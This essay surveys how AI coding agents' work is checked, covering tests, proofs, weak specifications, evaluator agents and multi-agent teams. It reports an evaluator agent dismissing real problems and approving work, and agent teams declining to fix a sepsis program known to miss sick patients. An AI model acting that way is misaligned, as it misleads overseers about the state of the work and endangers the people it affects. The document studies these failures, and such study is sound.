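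Running a program also produces evidence that the doer did not make up. If the program crashes, anyone can tell something is wrong without knowing what the program is for. Logic bugs, which make software break the unstated rules of how it should work, are harder to recognise. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), where an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. The faulty discount program, for example, ran without any such failure. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

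### Tests written after the code

A coding agent usually writes the tests as well as the program, so it also decides what counts as a correct answer. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much harm this does in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each of a large set of Python tasks, and kept programs that gave wrong answers. To concentrate on difficult faults, they dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest for each task.

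In one setup, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asked for tests. In the other, the model wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description detected 25%. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

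Withholding the faulty code made the difference, not starting a fresh session. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a fresh session given both the description and the faulty code detected 13 points fewer faults, on average, than one given only the description. Providing the code without the description lowered detection by only another 2 points, so models given the code apparently relied on it and made little use of the description. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question and correct its own tests, did not close the gap.

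Writing more tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and instructions to verify its work, and 4,374 when it had only the description, but the 7,789 tests detected fewer faults. Most sets of tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines, regardless of how the model had written them. The most likely explanation is that tests written with the code more often expected the wrong answer. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults, but when they did trigger one, they more often had the right answer to compare with the program's output.

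A test can also pass on faulty code because it doesn't trigger the fault. Two tests of the discount program, with orders of £50 and £200, would run every line and pass whichever way the agent had read the requirement. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests for buggy code, most of the tests that passed on it also passed on the corrected version. So a test that passes on buggy code may have checked something other than the bug, and its passing does not usually mean that the model took the bug for intended behaviour.

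For the same reason, we can't conclude that 86% of the faulty programs passed their tests. Some tests had a wrong expected answer that would also fail a correct program, and those did not count as detections. *FeatureArc* measured the pass rate more directly and found that agents' own tests passed in about 70% of the faulty stages. Even the better arrangement in the newer study missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had chosen hard ones and perhaps partly because the same model was reading the same description.

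Tests written from a description are only as good as the description. When Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately made some task descriptions vaguer in this experiment, tests written from them still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. But a vague description is different from a wrong one, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

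### What a proof settles

A machine-checked proof is a formal argument that a program has a certain property, written so that another program, the proof checker, can verify every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for language models, because even if a model produces nonsense, the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is small, people have verified it, and how plausible a step looks does not affect the result. The checker is therefore unlikely to accept an invalid proof step just because it looked convincing to the model.

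Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They address whether the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or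 a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code).

This is a much stronger result than fuzzing can give. A 10-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, which is too many for any fuzzer to try, but the proof covers all of them for these entry points.

The proof doesn't show that the library does its job. A decompression library that returned the wrong file without crashing could still have the proved property, as could the faulty discount program. The guarantee also excludes larger inputs and any function that the entry points never call. It applies to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and may not hold on the real machine if the model is wrong. Someone still has to check that the property is the one users need, that the entry points reach the code that matters and that the model is accurate, because the proof checker can't do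 so.

Faults do occur outside the boundary. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a tester who used Claude to attack a program whose proofs were written in Lean, a language for writing both software and proofs about it. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. Category Labs, which is verifying its Monad blockchain, says errors can also escape when people prove a property of a model of the software and the software then departs from that model.

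### Verified programs with nothing much proved

A high rate of accepted proofs may also mean little if the properties proved are weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can add a postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result, and the verifier then has to prove it.

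The researchers reproduced an existing method of generating Dafny programs, making ten attempts at each of 164 simple tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had shown, for example, that the program would finish, but nothing general about its answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification.

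That gap exaggerates the problem somewhat. A postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate document, and 3.4% of the accepted programs had one that made no such reference. The method also relied on examples that ran afterwards and was never meant to prove these programs correct. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the mistake was reporting the 99.1% as though it measured correctness.

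Their second experiment is a harder test because their own system rejected any program without a postcondition tied to the specification. The same model wrote the specification, the program and the proof. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is that the specifications didn't capture the tasks, but faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny could also be responsible.

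Vempaty and colleagues illustrate a weak specification with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification, and the proof that it does is valid.

### The shared cause moves upstream

Tests remove some of the errors that come from misreading code, and proofs remove those that come from trying too few inputs. In both cases, the main thing the doer and checker still share is the agent's understanding of the requirement. If the agent misreads "over £100" as "£100 or more", it can write the program, the postcondition and a valid proof to match. Its understanding can be wrong even when everyone is careful. Knight and Leveson, for example, had not noticed that the launch specification was ambiguous about angles.

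Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. But they think formal methods are still excellent for finding bugs, because translating code into a formal model forces people and AI models to state their assumptions. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He used a couple of short prompts to ask Claude to formalise some of Anthropic's software, and got 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. But finding these bugs does not show that the remaining code is correct.

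Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the related point that you have to state a property before you can verify it. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system's state changes over time, and one of his example properties is that at most one traffic light is ever green. A junction where every light stays red forever also has this property. To exclude it, someone has to think to add that each light eventually turns green, and both people and models are bad at noticing when this sort of requirement is missing.

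A specification can be tested against examples. One method, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on answers already known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program should accept 7 and reject 0. The weak specification accepts both, which exposes the fault. The examples must not come from the same misreading as the specification. For the discount, a developer could ask the customer whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies. The customer can answer without understanding code or proofs, and the answer provides evidence that rereading could not.

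### How developers check long runs

An engineering article from Anthropic describes how one of its engineers set up Claude to build whole applications over several hours. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and a separate evaluator checked it. Besides reading the code, the evaluator clicked through the running application in a web browser, as a user would, and tested the database.

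The generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean for each stage before the generator wrote any code for it. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria. This fixed the standard before the code existed, which is what helped in the experiment on tests. But both agents took the standard from the planner's specification, so they could share any mistake in it. The engineer told the planner to leave out detailed technical instructions because an error in them would spread through everything built on them.

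A separate evaluator was lenient by default. In early runs, it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote its instructions. At these points, the engineer was reviewing the evaluator rather than every piece of work. According to Anthropic, making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

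The evaluator was useful for finding omissions. In a music program, it reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. Pressing a button shows whether it works, even if its code looks complete. However, the evaluator could not hear, so it was little help in judging the music.

In a comparison on the video game program, a single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The full arrangement produced a playable but flawed game at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the full arrangement also had a planner and a much more ambitious specification, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

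The developers changed the arrangement as models improved. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had started fresh sessions during a job, each with a written handover from the last, because the model tended to finish too early as its context filled up. They dropped these sessions when Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not have the problem. The sessions were meant to keep the doer working, so dropping them gives little evidence about whether a checker benefits from a fresh session. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that developers should keep questioning their assumptions about what a model cannot do alone.

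With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer also replaced the check after every stage with a check at the end of the build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model could do reliably, but it still helped with tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Large jobs often go to a team of agents, each with its own part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same Claude model. They repeated the comparison with five models and tried several ways of organising the checks.

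One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 a patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

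Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for the two others. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

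Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they found that it would miss sick patients. Some treated the problem as another agent's job. This resembles social loafing among nurses, although the agents were mostly keeping to their assigned parts, which is often what a developer wants.

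The researchers used a regression to see how much of the gap this behaviour explained. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap was 18 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, 17 after adjusting for whether one had discovered the harm, and 4 after adjusting for whether one had tried to fix it. So evidence from a test helped little unless an agent acted on it. Such adjustments can't prove what caused the gap, and they explained it much less well on the news task.

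Their measure of the behaviour also has a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already had the outcome of each run when it judged from the agents' records what they had done. This made it a primed check, though it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

Extra reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another and having the manager review everything. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. This table shows the average gain over an ordinary team on that task, before the adjustments for behaviour:

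| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification for the whole team | 15 points |
| One coder responsible for safety | 26 points |
| Safety specification and responsible coder | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The responsible coder may have worked better than a reviewer because it could change any file to fix a problem, while a reviewer could only approve work or send it back. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, but it seems to have made each agent more cautious about its own part.

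Combining the two was also the most reliable arrangement on the news task, though with Claude Opus 4.6 the team was still 8 points behind a single agent. An agent responsible for ethics also improved business proposals by teams running on Claude Opus 4.1. Each team used only one Claude model, so the study can't show whether a team with more varied members would behave differently.

### A run of 100 steps

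Small differences between checks matter more over a long job. Suppose an agent carries out 100 steps and has a 1% chance of making an error at each one. With no checks, the chance of a run without any errors is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6%.

Now add a check after every step that catches 70% of errors. The chance that a step leaves an error behind falls to 0.3%, and 0.997¹⁰⁰ is 74.0%. The table compares this with other arrangements:

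| Checks after each step | Chance that a step leaves an error | Runs without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 36.6% |
| One that catches 70% | 0.3% | 74.0% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.3 | 0.153% | 85.8% |
| Two, independent | 0.09% | 91.4% |
| Any number, if a fifth of errors lie in a shared blind spot | At least 0.2% | At most 81.9% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the second check gives about two-thirds of the improvement that an independent one would. A blind spot is a more serious limit. If the check that catches 70% of errors can never catch a fifth of them, it must catch 87.5% of the rest. A second check of the same kind then raises the share of error-free runs from 74.0% to 80.8%, close to the maximum for checks with that blind spot.

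Suppose the developer instead adds a weaker check that rests on different evidence. It catches only half of all errors, including half of those in the first check's blind spot. With this check added, 86.1% of runs are free of errors, so it is the better one to add. Halving the agent's own error rate and keeping only the original check would give the same result.

These figures assume that the agent repairs every error a check catches. If it repairs only 80% of them, 64.3% of runs with a single check end without errors, rather than 74.0%. An agent may not repair the errors that are caught. MirageCheck caught many more wrong answers about medical images than ordinary self-review did, but left accuracy almost unchanged.

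The calculation also assumes that checks never reject correct work. If a check wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, an average run would have about five false alarms and one real error. The agent might introduce new errors when responding to the false alarms.

Finally, it assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. In practice, an agent that misreads the request at the start may repeat the mistake in dozens of steps. At the same average error rate, more runs would then have no errors, but each failed run would have many. A developer who expects such errors has more reason to check the agent's reading of the request before the first step.
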